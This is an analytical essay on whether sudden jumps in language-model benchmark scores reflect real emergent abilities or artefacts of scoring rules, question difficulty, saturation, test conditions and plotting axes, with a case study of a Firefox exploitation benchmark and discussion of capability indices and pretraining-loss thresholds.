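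The formula fits the three-digit addition scores that Berti and colleagues reported for GPT-3. If the curve is set to pass through 1% at 6 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion, it gives about 10% at 13 billion, where the reported accuracy is 8%. This is a weak test because the curve has two adjustable constants and there are only three data points, but it does show that the addition scores can be explained without a threshold.

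Schaeffer and colleagues then tested the idea on four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. On answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped between model sizes. When the team rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to correct an answer, the models improved smoothly. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as pᴸ predicts. But there was no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap, so the smooth trend across four models can't rule out a jump in that range.

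The team could not run such tests on other companies' models, so it turned to the published results of BIG-bench. At most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred scoring rules produced a pattern that looked like emergence. In a separate list of emergent abilities that Wei compiled by hand, more than 92% appeared under either exact string match or multiple-choice grade. Exact string match requires the whole answer to be right, while multiple-choice grade gives a point if the model puts the most probability on the right option. The 92% would be stronger evidence if it came with the share of *all* BIG-bench results that used those two rules, since nearly every jump would appear under them anyway if nearly every task used them.

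The survey also points out that a few results would probably look like sudden jumps by chance alone, because about 220 tasks, 40 scoring rules and 10 model families make some 88,000 combinations (the paper gives the product as about a million).

In the last part of the study, the team deliberately created jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported emergent abilities. One family of networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, with an error that fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the team counted only reconstructions with an error below a cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they got credit only for classifying a whole group of images correctly. These experiments prove that a scoring rule is enough to create the pattern, but not that it caused any particular jump in a language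 model. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise say that their paper doesn't claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### Progress too small to see

All-or-nothing scoring hides early progress. Three successive models with per-step success rates of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 would complete a 20-step task about once in a million attempts, once in 27,000 and once in 1,250. The third model is more than 800 times as likely to succeed as the first, but all three would probably score zero on a test of 100 such tasks.

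Zero successes is therefore weak evidence of zero ability. If a model fails all 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, with 95% confidence. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that the usual formula for the margin of error fails here, because it gives a margin of zero when there are no successes. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the GPT-3 models many more arithmetic questions, even the small ones scored above chance.

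Writing thousands of new questions is expensive. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead had the model try the same question repeatedly in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers until r of them are right and estimates the success rate as r/K, where K is the number of answers sampled. They set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after about 100,000 attempts, which let them detect success rates of around one in 100,000.

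They used it on models they had trained themselves, with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. Small models score zero in ordinary testing on a BIG-bench task that involves naming a film from a row of emojis. With PassUntil, they measured success rates that rose steadily with size. The rates followed the same kind of formula as before, exp(−cN^(−α)), where c and α are now positive constants, so a plot of ln(−ln(success rate)) against ln N should be a straight line, which a tester can extend to larger models.

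Hu and colleagues fitted such curves to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of the largest model. Their best prediction was a success rate of 5.987% on a set of programming problems, where the measured rate was 5.990%. The other three predictions from their more detailed method were off by about 2%, 3% and, on the emoji task, 19%. All of these success rates were below 6%, and the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next. The results show that progress near zero can be regular, but not that anyone could have predicted the steep part of the curve from far below.

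The method has two weaknesses. First, it doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, where guessing succeeds a quarter of the time and hides small gains. Lucky guesses are a risk on other tests too, so the team dropped films whose titles are common words, such as "it". Second, the estimate r/K is too high on average when r is small. With a true success rate of 1% and r = 1, it averages 4.7%. The formula (r − 1)/(K − 1), with r at least 2, removes this bias.

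### Why multiple-choice scores are erratic

A multiple-choice question has only one step, so pᴸ can't explain a jump there. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies a different cause, the probability the model gives to the wrong options.

Suppose a model puts a probability of 0.4 on the right answer to a question with four options. If it puts 0.2 on each of the others, it scores a point because the right answer has the highest probability. If it puts 0.6 on a single wrong option, it scores nothing. The score depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options, and that division changes unevenly as models grow.

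The team measured the effect on five model families and twelve benchmarks, one question at a time. For about 90% of the questions in ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute. That fell to about 40% of the questions when the team used the right answer's share of the total probability on the listed options, and it fell further when they converted this share into right-or-wrong accuracy. The other benchmarks followed a similar pattern. A model family can therefore give steadily more probability to the right answers while its test score changes erratically.

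A popular remedy is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones (1 for the right option and 0 for the rest). Lower is better. The score is continuous, and the 2023 study used it to argue that the jumps in Google's LaMDA models on multiple-choice tasks disappear when the scoring rule changes. The 2024 study found that the Brier score does little to restore the link between scores and compute, because it also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options.

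The Brier score can also improve when the model has learned nothing about the questions. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) note in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that on a four-option test, putting 25% on every option earns a Brier score of 0.75. A model that puts all its probability on one option at random averages 1.5. If training only makes that model less confident, its Brier score falls smoothly from 1.5 to 0.75 while its accuracy stays at 25%. A smooth Brier curve is therefore evidence of gradual progress on the task only where it is below the score for spreading probability evenly across the options.

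### When only complete success matters

Defenders of emergence replied that partial credit can measure the wrong thing. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei grants that 37 may be a closer answer to 15 + 23 than −2.591, but argues that the user wants 38 and that any scheme for rewarding near misses is arbitrary. Koyejo took the opposite view in Quanta Magazine, saying that 376 seems a much more accurate answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34. Both are right, because a user who needs the sum needs the exact answer, while near misses help researchers see how the model is changing.

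In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares a model's improvement to that of an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps gradually higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Barak accepts that many abrupt curves become smooth under another measure, but denies that all emergent abilities are a mirage. Real tasks, especially those that require reasoning, often consist of many parts that must all succeed, and one error early in a long chain of reasoning can ruin everything after it. Often nobody knows how to divide such a task into simpler parts until someone has solved it. Developers may therefore be able to predict a model's loss precisely without knowing which new tasks it will solve.

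This argument shows why jumps matter in practice, but it doesn't support comparing them to phase transitions. The athlete's body changes gradually, and the result changes sharply because the bar is at a fixed height. A company deciding whether to hand over its bookkeeping should care whether the model meets the required standard, but someone asking whether the model's way of generalising changed abruptly needs to know how far above or below that standard it performs.

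Wei also complained that nobody had used smooth measures to predict when an all-or-nothing score would rise sharply. The computer scientist Tianshi Li similarly told Quanta Magazine that the abilities remain unpredictable as long as nobody can say which scores will jump and when. The predictions by Hu and colleagues partly answer this objection, but they cover only small models and low success rates. Until someone can make such predictions over a large range of model sizes, a jump in a score may still be unexpected even if the underlying improvement is gradual.

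### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

Some jumps remain when the scoring rule changes. Wei gives the example of a BIG-bench task in which models transcribe text into the phonetic alphabet, where the loss itself has a large kink as models grow. On another task, several partial-credit scores rise sharply at the same model size as the all-or-nothing score.

Du and colleagues provide a more systematic case. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested many checkpoints of each. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, accuracy stayed near 25% until pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. The probability that the models gave to the right option also turned upward at that loss, so the use of accuracy as the score can't alone explain the change. A similar Chinese exam set gave the same result. Scores on two sets of mathematical word problems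 also began to rise at a loss of about 2.2. But the team checked continuous scores only on the exam questions, so the need to get several steps right in each answer could still explain the sudden rise on the word problems. On every test, scores climbed gradually after the initial upturn.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times to add numbers of up to 35 digits, changing only the random seed, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, depending on whether the model could add the longer numbers. Exact-match scoring might have created this split, but the two groups remained when the team used a continuous measure instead, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, even where the most common result jumped.

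They found a similar split in Qwen2.5, a 0.5-billion-parameter language model, when they reset part of it at random and trained it further, repeating this 80 times. The models' losses on MMLU fell into two clearly separate groups, which differed mainly in whether a model had relearned to answer in the multiple-choice format. A jump can therefore survive a change of scoring rule and still have little to do with solving the problems.

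Hu and colleagues also found improvement too fast for the scoring rule to explain. On five of eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt, success rates rose faster with model size than their formula allows. They proved that multi-step scoring can't cause this. If the steps of a task improve at different rates, the quick ones drive the early gains and the slowest one eventually holds the score back, so growth slows relative to the formula. They suggest that a model contains more than one method for the task and that the better one takes over as the model grows. They tested this idea only by fitting a curve with more adjustable constants to results from tests of 20 questions each. They call the pattern "accelerated emergence", but the measured success rates rose smoothly, not in a sudden jump.

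These cases are consistent with the conclusion of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the internal workings of models, that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. The review adds that sharp changes also appear in continuous measures within single training runs. The metric argument shows that a jump in an all-or-nothing score is not enough to infer a jump in the model. Any given jump may or may not be an artefact, so researchers have to check each one.

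### How to run the check

The tester should first re-mark the answers that produced the jump, giving partial credit. The tester has to choose the marking rule in advance, because anyone who tries enough rules can find one that makes a jump appear or disappear. For a task with steps, the natural choice is the share of steps that are right. Raising that share to the power L, the number of steps, then shows how much of the jump the original scoring rule can account for.

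The next step is to run the older model many more times on the tasks it failed. Detecting a success rate of one in 1,000 takes a few thousand attempts per task, or fewer if there are many similar tasks to pool. Both models need the same number of attempts and the same rule for combining them. On multiple-choice tests, the tester should record the probability the model assigns to the right answer before comparing it with the other options. Companies often withhold these probabilities for their newest models. The best substitute is then a version of the test with written answers.

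*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, recommends further variations: grouping questions by difficulty, changing the wording of the prompts and removing worked examples from them. A jump that still appears after these changes is harder to dismiss as an artefact.

| Result | How to read it |
|---|---|
| Partial credit rises steadily across several models, and pᴸ roughly reproduces the original scores | The scoring rule accounts for the sharpness, and the jump is no evidence of a phase transition |
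| The older model succeeds occasionally when it has many more attempts | The ability was present but unreliable, and the original test was too small to detect it |
| The older model never succeeds in n attempts | Its success rate is probably below 3/n, which may still be above zero |
| The probability of the right answer rises steadily but multiple-choice accuracy jumps | The wrong options, or the cut-off between right and wrong, made the jump |
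| Partial credit jumps at the same point as the original score | The scoring rule is not the main cause, but the test items, the training inputs or the answer format could be |
| Only two models are available, and partial credit differs between them | The comparison measures the size of the improvement, but can't show whether it was gradual |

A steady continuous score does not rule out a phase transition, as Cui and colleagues showed with an attention layer. A tester who suspects that a model has changed its method therefore has to look for that change directly instead of rescoring the answers.

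## Checking whether the benchmark made the jump

Even with a fair scoring rule, the choice of questions can make steady improvement look sudden. If the questions are all about equally hard, an improving model will start answering nearly all of them correctly at about the same time.

### Question difficulty and the shape of the curve

Item response theory puts this effect into a formula. Psychologists developed the theory, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* recounts, to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the test. Each person, or here each model, has an ability, and each question (an "item") has a difficulty on the same scale. The chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between the two:

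chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)/w))

This is an S-curve when plotted against ability, and it passes through 50% where ability equals difficulty. A larger width w makes the curve more gradual. A model succeeds 73% of the time when its ability is w above the difficulty, and 27% of the time when its ability is w below it.

In an invented example, the width is 3, an old model has an ability of 143 and its successor has 157. If every question has a difficulty of 150, the old model is 7 points short and scores 1/(1 + e^2.33), or 9%, while the new model is 7 points above and scores 91%. If the difficulties instead run evenly from 120 to 180, each model gets nearly all the questions below its ability right and nearly all those above it wrong, so the old model scores about 23/60, or 38%, and the new one about 37/60, or 62%.

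| Ability | Score if every difficulty is 150 | Score if difficulties run from 120 to 180 |
|---|---|---|
| 136 | 1% | 27% |
| 143 | 9% | 38% |
| 150 | 50% | 50% |
| 157 | 91% | 62% |
| 164 | 99% | 73% |

The improvement looks like a new ability on the first test and like ordinary progress on the second. Adding more questions of difficulty 150 would make scores on the first test less noisy but wouldn't make their rise any steeper, so the rise is a crossover.

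Test writers have to choose between sensitivity and range. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a thousand questions of similar difficulty can detect small differences in ability, but only within a narrow range. A thousand questions of mixed difficulty cover a wide range, but the results are noisier because few of the questions help with any one comparison.

Real benchmarks differ in steepness too. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group calculates its capability index, compares WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Epoch rates the two as equally difficult. When a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML, or two and a half years at the recent pace of 14 points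 a year, and about 13 points on ARC-AGI, or eleven months.

### How test sets and test conditions mislead

A test stops showing improvement once models get close to its highest achievable score. This is called saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) looked for saturation in 60 text benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They count a benchmark as saturated when the best models are near the highest score yet seen and chance alone could explain the differences between them. Their index is exp(−(gap/error)²), where the gap is the difference between the best and fifth-best scores and the error is the standard error of that difference. The index was high or very high for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

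That count depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. The usual standard error of a score s on n questions is √(s(1 − s)/n), but Akhtar and colleagues replace n with its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the comparison. For a benchmark of 1,000 questions on which the five best models score between 88% and 92%, this means replacing 1,000 with about 32, which gives a saturation index of 0.75. They class that as high. With the usual formula, the index would be close to zero. They report that only 18% of their benchmarks stay in the same category under the usual formula, although the ranking changes little. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that about half of the benchmarks are saturated.

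Saturation usually hides jumps, but it can help create one later. When testers move to a harder test and compare the newest model with a much older one, several releases' worth of improvement can appear as a single step. The best models can also bunch together at a low score, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. Such a benchmark may start to separate models again after a change such as the arrival of reasoning models, and its scores over time then look like those of an emergent ability.

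Leaked questions can produce a jump with no change in ability. If a model has memorised a share f of the answers and would otherwise score s, it scores f + (1 − f)s. With s at 10% and 40% of the answers leaked, it scores 46%. The jump can appear between two models if the questions leak after the older model's training data ends and before the newer model's does. Keeping the test private should help. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were no less saturated than public ones, but this is weak evidence against keeping tests private, since only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private and saturation is a different problem from leakage.

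Errors in the answer key limit how high a model can score. If the key is wrong for one question in ten, a perfect model gets 90%, and correcting the key can then add ten points without any change in the model. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the report that a developer publishes on a model's tests), Anthropic warns that its results on Cybench, a set of security puzzles, may not match earlier ones because it had found correct solutions marked as wrong. Comparing a new model's corrected score with an old model's uncorrected one would therefore overstate the improvement. Impossible tasks also limit scores. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats 65% as the highest possible score on one security benchmark, after its creators estimated that 60–70% of the tasks were feasible. With that limit, a model that scores 60% has solved about 92% of the feasible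 tasks.

SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks, had both faults. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models kept failing had tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI also found that scores increasingly reflected how much models had trained on the software projects the tasks came from.

Scores on small tests are noisy. Anthropic used 35 of the Cybench puzzles. If two equally good models would each solve half of such a set on average, with one attempt per puzzle, their scores will often differ by more than 10 points by chance, and occasionally by more than 20. On CyberGym, a benchmark with 1,507 tasks, Anthropic reports 67% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview. The margin of error for that 16-point difference is about 3 points, so chance can't explain it.

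Test conditions, such as the number of tokens a model may spend on a task, can change between models even when the questions stay the same. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 used 275 million tokens, almost four times the median for competing models, to earn its top score on a nine-part index, and took an average of 45 minutes per task. Part of its lead may come from the extra tokens, and only rerunning the other models with the same budget could show how much. Anthropic's outside testers found that Mythos Preview was still improving on security tasks when it reached their token limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced a bigger jump.

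Changed software has the same effect. OpenAI rebuilt the set-up for one of its security tests between o3 and GPT-5, so Epoch AI treats the earlier and later results as separate benchmarks. Test conditions can also hide an improvement. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, independent testers ran Claude Fable 5 with Anthropic's safeguards on and got a combined pass rate of 22.0%, slightly behind GPT-5.5 at 24.0%. That score describes the model as customers receive it, so it doesn't show what the underlying model can do without the safeguards.

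Selective reporting can make gradual progress look like a series of breakthroughs. Suppose a large collection of benchmarks has difficulties evenly spaced from 120 to 180, each as steep as the first test in the example above. When a model's ability goes from 143 to 157, the score on the benchmark at 150 rises from 9% to 91%. When the next model reaches 171, the score on the benchmark at 164 rises by the same amount. A company that publicised only the benchmark that moved most would announce a jump with every release, although ability rose by 14 points each time and the average over the whole collection climbed steadily. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers may pick their best results, and Epoch AI tries to limit the effect by running some tests itself and collecting scores from independent leaderboards.

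### From 1% to 72% on Firefox

One of the most widely repeated jumps of 2026 came from a test of whether models could turn known faults in Firefox into working attacks. In March, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had done this twice in several hundred attempts, at a cost of about $4,000, and only in a test environment. A month later it announced Mythos Preview, which it said had succeeded 181 times.

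By then Anthropic had turned the exercise into a standard test on Firefox 147. Each attempt started from one of 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found, with five attempts per group (250 in total). The grader gave 1 for full success, 0.5 for partial control and 0 for no progress. *Firefox 147*, a page that transcribes this part of the system card, gives full-success rates of 0.8% for Opus 4.6 and 72.4% for Mythos Preview. Commentators rounded these to 1% and 72%.

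Critics objected that the test was much easier than attacking a real browser. The test environment contained Firefox's JavaScript engine but left out other layers of defence, including the sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. They also pointed out that nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two bugs, which Mozilla had since fixed. Both facts come from Anthropic's system card. Anthropic repeated the test without those two bugs, and the rate of full success fell to 4.4%, according to *Section 3*, a transcription of the card's security chapter.

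The missing defences limit what 72% implies about real browsers, but they don't explain the difference between the models, because neither model faced them. The two bugs matter more for the comparison. An attempt could start from any of the 50 groups and still end up using the same two bugs, so the 250 attempts were close to 250 repetitions of one or two questions. Like the invented test on which every difficulty is 150, this benchmark was bound to show a very large change if the new model could handle those questions and the old one couldn't.

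The improvement may remain without the two bugs, even though Mythos Preview's score falls to 4.4%. On the original test, its odds of full success (successes per failure) were about 325 times those of Opus 4.6. In item response theory, that ratio stays the same on harder questions with the same width. If that held here, Opus 4.6 would have succeeded about once in 7,000 attempts without the two bugs, far too rarely for a test of this size to detect. The calculation is rough because Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice on the original test, but it shows that a low score for the new model is weak evidence about the distance between the models.

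The partial successes are more informative. Opus 4.6 achieved at least partial control in 15.2% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 84.0%. Without the two bugs, the figures were 7.6% and 85.2%. The gap remains large under a more lenient score and a different set of bugs, so memory of two published fixes can't explain it.

The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 4.4% to 12.0% after Anthropic removed the two bugs. Anthropic suspects that the model had recognised the bugs as promising and spent its effort on them without success. Sonnet 4.6 was well behind Opus 4.6 with the bugs included and slightly ahead without them, though chance could explain the slight lead. Such a reversal can't be explained by a theory in which each model has a single ability.

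Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. It estimates that Mythos Preview is about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 is about 3 months ahead. Some observers had seen little difference between the two models. Epoch AI attributes this to some tests using an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the released version, and to several benchmarks being close to saturation. Newer and harder benchmarks showed a clear gap.

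Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at *finding* vulnerabilities. In April, 21 organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 level, and in May they recorded 262% more. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities with the same funding. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in the code library curl, which other AI tools had already searched.

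The evidence supports a real and unusually large improvement in the ability that the Firefox test was meant to measure. The seven-month lead over the trend is a better guide to its size than the rise from 1% to 72%, which depends on two bugs in one version of one browser. Neither figure can show that the change was abrupt. GPT-5.5 and the early checkpoint both fall between the trend and the released model on Epoch AI's index, but that is too few models to tell whether the improvement was gradual or abrupt.

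### Combining many benchmarks into one index

Since any single benchmark can mislead, researchers combine many of them. A capability index also makes it possible to follow progress for longer than one test allows, because, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on 41 benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Overview* explains. It treats each one as a single item in the formula above:

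expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which is 1 divided by the width. Nobody can measure any of the three directly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a circular problem, in which models count as capable if they do well on hard benchmarks, and benchmarks count as hard if capable models do badly on them. To solve it, a program searches for the values of C, D and α for all models and benchmarks that together best reproduce the scores. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared through other models tested on both.

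Many different scales fit the scores equally well. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it reports a range of plausible values for every other model. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end give little information about the model's capability.

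Anthropic's internal version, AECI, uses the same method on different data. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public collection, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. Few tests and models link the two sets of data, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI values with public ECI values. To get error bars, Anthropic recalculates the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. It considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty, because another reasonable choice could raise or lower Mythos Preview's position. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* also shows that results depend on which benchmarks are included, by recalculating models' capabilities from their scores in one field, such as mathematics or software engineering.

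### Whether capability has natural units

A sharp rise on an index can still come from how the index spaces its units. Epoch AI describes ECI as linear, so that in theory going from 100 to 110 is as impressive as going from 140 to 150. This is true by construction, because the index adds up steps on an S-curve that treats a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark as equal to one from 73% to 88%. The scores don't show that those two improvements are equally large in any other sense.

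A change of units makes the problem plain. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Define a new capability scale X = 2^(C/5) and convert the difficulties in the same way to Y = 2^(D/5). The formula then becomes

expected score = 1 / (1 + (Y/X)^k), with k = 5α/ln 2

The new scale predicts the same score for every model on every benchmark, but a gain of 5 points a year on the old scale becomes a doubling every year on the new one. Progress is therefore a straight line on the old scale and an exponential curve on the new one, and no benchmark result can favour either. Thermometers avoid this problem because physics gives equal steps of temperature an independent meaning. Nobody has an equivalent for AI capability, which is why sceptics argue that it has no natural scale.

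The sceptics' second argument is that benchmarks change along with the models, because designers choose tasks that current models do badly on. If newer benchmarks are unusually good at separating newer models, the index could show faster progress even if the models' rate of improvement hasn't changed. The calculation is supposed to allow for this by giving such benchmarks steeper slopes, but that requires assuming that every benchmark has an S-curve of the same basic shape. There is no obvious reason why this should be true of chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks alike.

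The objection is a serious but limited problem for anyone looking for a phase transition. Smoothly rescaling the axis can bend a straight line or straighten a curved one, so claims about acceleration depend on the choice of scale. Rescaling can't remove a true break, because a quantity that skips intermediate values will still skip them after any smooth rescaling. But with data from only a few releases, a suitable rescaling can make almost any rise look gentle or steep.

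Defenders of the index can accept most of this. A model that ranks above another on ECI also ranks above it on any equivalent scale, and the predictions stay the same too, as the formula for X shows. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, uses it to forecast future capabilities and to look for sudden accelerations. These forecasts can turn out to be wrong, so they are a better test of the index than any argument about its units.

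A tester can also use prediction to check a particular jump. The tester estimates the new model's capability from its scores on other benchmarks, and uses older models' scores to estimate the difficulty and slope of the benchmark where the jump occurred. The formula then gives an expected score. If a model's capability rises from 140 to 150 and its ARC-AGI score goes from 25% to 72%, the benchmark's steepness accounts for the whole jump. A score far above the expected one needs another explanation, such as leaked questions, training aimed at that kind of task, a larger token budget or an ability that the other benchmarks don't measure.

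This check works worst for the newest models. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which left the model's position on AECI uncertain. New benchmarks are also hard to use if older models all score close to zero on them, because those scores barely constrain the slope of the curve.

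## Choosing what to plot the scores against

The choice of horizontal axis can create or remove a jump as easily as the scoring rule can. Most graphs of AI progress plot scores against release date, training compute or pretraining loss. Until late 2026, outsiders could seldom use loss for frontier models because companies kept the figures secret. OpenAI and Anthropic then published theirs within two weeks of each other.

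On 22 November, Pachocki disclosed the losses of OpenAI's models and proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on loss, and not cross them until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December, disclosing its models' losses and arguing that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. The policy dispute depends on how much a model's loss reveals about its abilities.

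### The same scores on different axes

Even the spacing of an axis can make a steady trend look like a sudden jump. Suppose a score rises by 8 percentage points for every 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. On an ordinary axis, the graph is a straight line. A logarithmic axis gives every tenfold increase in compute the same width. The score is 0.008% at 10²² FLOP, 0.08% at 10²³, 0.8% at 10²⁴, 8% at 10²⁵ and 80% at 10²⁶, so on this axis the ability seems to be missing for most of the range and then appear.

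Switching to a different quantity can change the picture even more, because two models may share a value on one axis and be far apart on another. Anthropic's figures include three internal models that it has not released. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives their losses and their scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index:

| Internal model | Loss | AECI |
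|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The score rose 6 points in one month and then 4.5 points over the next two, so progress seems to have slowed by more than half when plotted against time. The same scores plotted against loss are close to a straight line, rising 0.86 points for each 0.001 drop in loss and then 0.75.

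Three older OpenAI models show the reverse. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, o1 in December 2024 and o3 in April 2025, and their AECI scores are 127, 142.5 and 149. The score rose quickly but fairly evenly over time, by about 2.2 points a month and then 1.6. Their losses, however, are almost identical, at 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902, because OpenAI had added large-scale reinforcement learning, which doesn't affect the loss of the pretrained model. On a graph against loss, the score rises 22 points almost vertically, and someone who saw only that graph might wrongly conclude that models switch to a new kind of behaviour at a loss of 0.90.

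### What release dates and compute leave out

Companies decide when to release their models, so plotting scores against release dates can mislead. In August 2026, before releasing Fable 5.2, Anthropic already had an internal model with nearly the same loss (0.238, compared with 0.237 for Fable 5.2). If a company trains four models, each 5 points better than the one before, and releases only the first and the last, the public sees a jump of 15 points. More frequent releases can also look like faster progress, so Epoch AI ran a version of its trend analysis that fills in the days between record-setting models.

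The release date is also a poor control parameter, because it has no effect of its own on the model and stands in for everything the developer changed since the last release. A physicist who changed the temperature, pressure and material together would likewise learn little from plotting the results against time.

Compute is better in this respect, since developers choose it directly, but it leaves out improvements in method. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured these improvements by training small models on various combinations of each year's public training recipe and public text collection from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about 44 times less compute than in 2019 to reach the same benchmark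 scores. On a graph of scores against compute, that progress would appear as a vertical rise. Frontier models use millions of times more compute than these small models, so the exact factors may not carry over.

The effect seems large at the frontier as well. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, in many cases far less. According to 机器之心, Kaplan considers total training compute a much worse guide to a model's abilities than pretraining loss, because better algorithms now account for most of the gains.

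Researchers sometimes correct for better methods by plotting scores against "effective compute", the amount of compute an older method would have needed for the same result. But they estimate the correction from performance, so a sudden improvement in a model can be counted as extra effective compute and not show up as a jump in the graph.

### OpenAI's milestones

Loss seems to avoid both problems. It doesn't depend on when a company releases a model, and it reflects better data and algorithms as well as more compute. Pachocki's post also connects particular losses to particular abilities. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values, and 杨's *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (2026) describes the abilities in more detail. The middle column below converts each loss to e^(−loss), the typical probability (geometric mean) that the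 model gives to the right next token.

| Loss | Typical probability | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Further abilities, so far unknown |

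These apparent thresholds could equally be labels that someone attached to a smooth curve afterwards. Parents who mark a child's height on a door frame could write "first walked" at 75 cm and "first read a book" at 115 cm. The labels would be accurate, and most children would reach them in the same order. But they wouldn't show that anything special happens at 115 cm, because many other things improve as a child grows. The same applies to a series of models in which data, size and post-training all improve as loss falls.

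The models are also too far apart to locate a threshold. OpenAI disclosed no model between GPT-3.5 at 0.99 and GPT-4 at 0.91, so step-by-step reasoning could have appeared anywhere in that range or developed gradually across it. The list records when people noticed an ability but doesn't include scores for that ability from the models just before and after.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, responded that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which losses, as Mowshowitz reports. This is a good reason to doubt that the list can forecast anything, but a weaker argument against the existence of thresholds. People learned the freezing point of water by measuring it, and they trust the number because everyone who repeats the measurement gets the same answer. Similarly, several developers would need to find the same ability at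 the same loss, which they can't check while each company measures loss on its own private text.

Pachocki's last entry is a prediction, and its timing may soon be testable because OpenAI already has an internal model at 0.732. But the prediction doesn't specify which abilities will appear. According to 杨, Pachocki expects ones that nobody can test for yet. Any new success by a model in that range would therefore seem to confirm the prediction, and a failure would be hard to recognise. A useful prediction would specify the tasks in advance and the scores expected at 0.72, 0.70 and 0.68.

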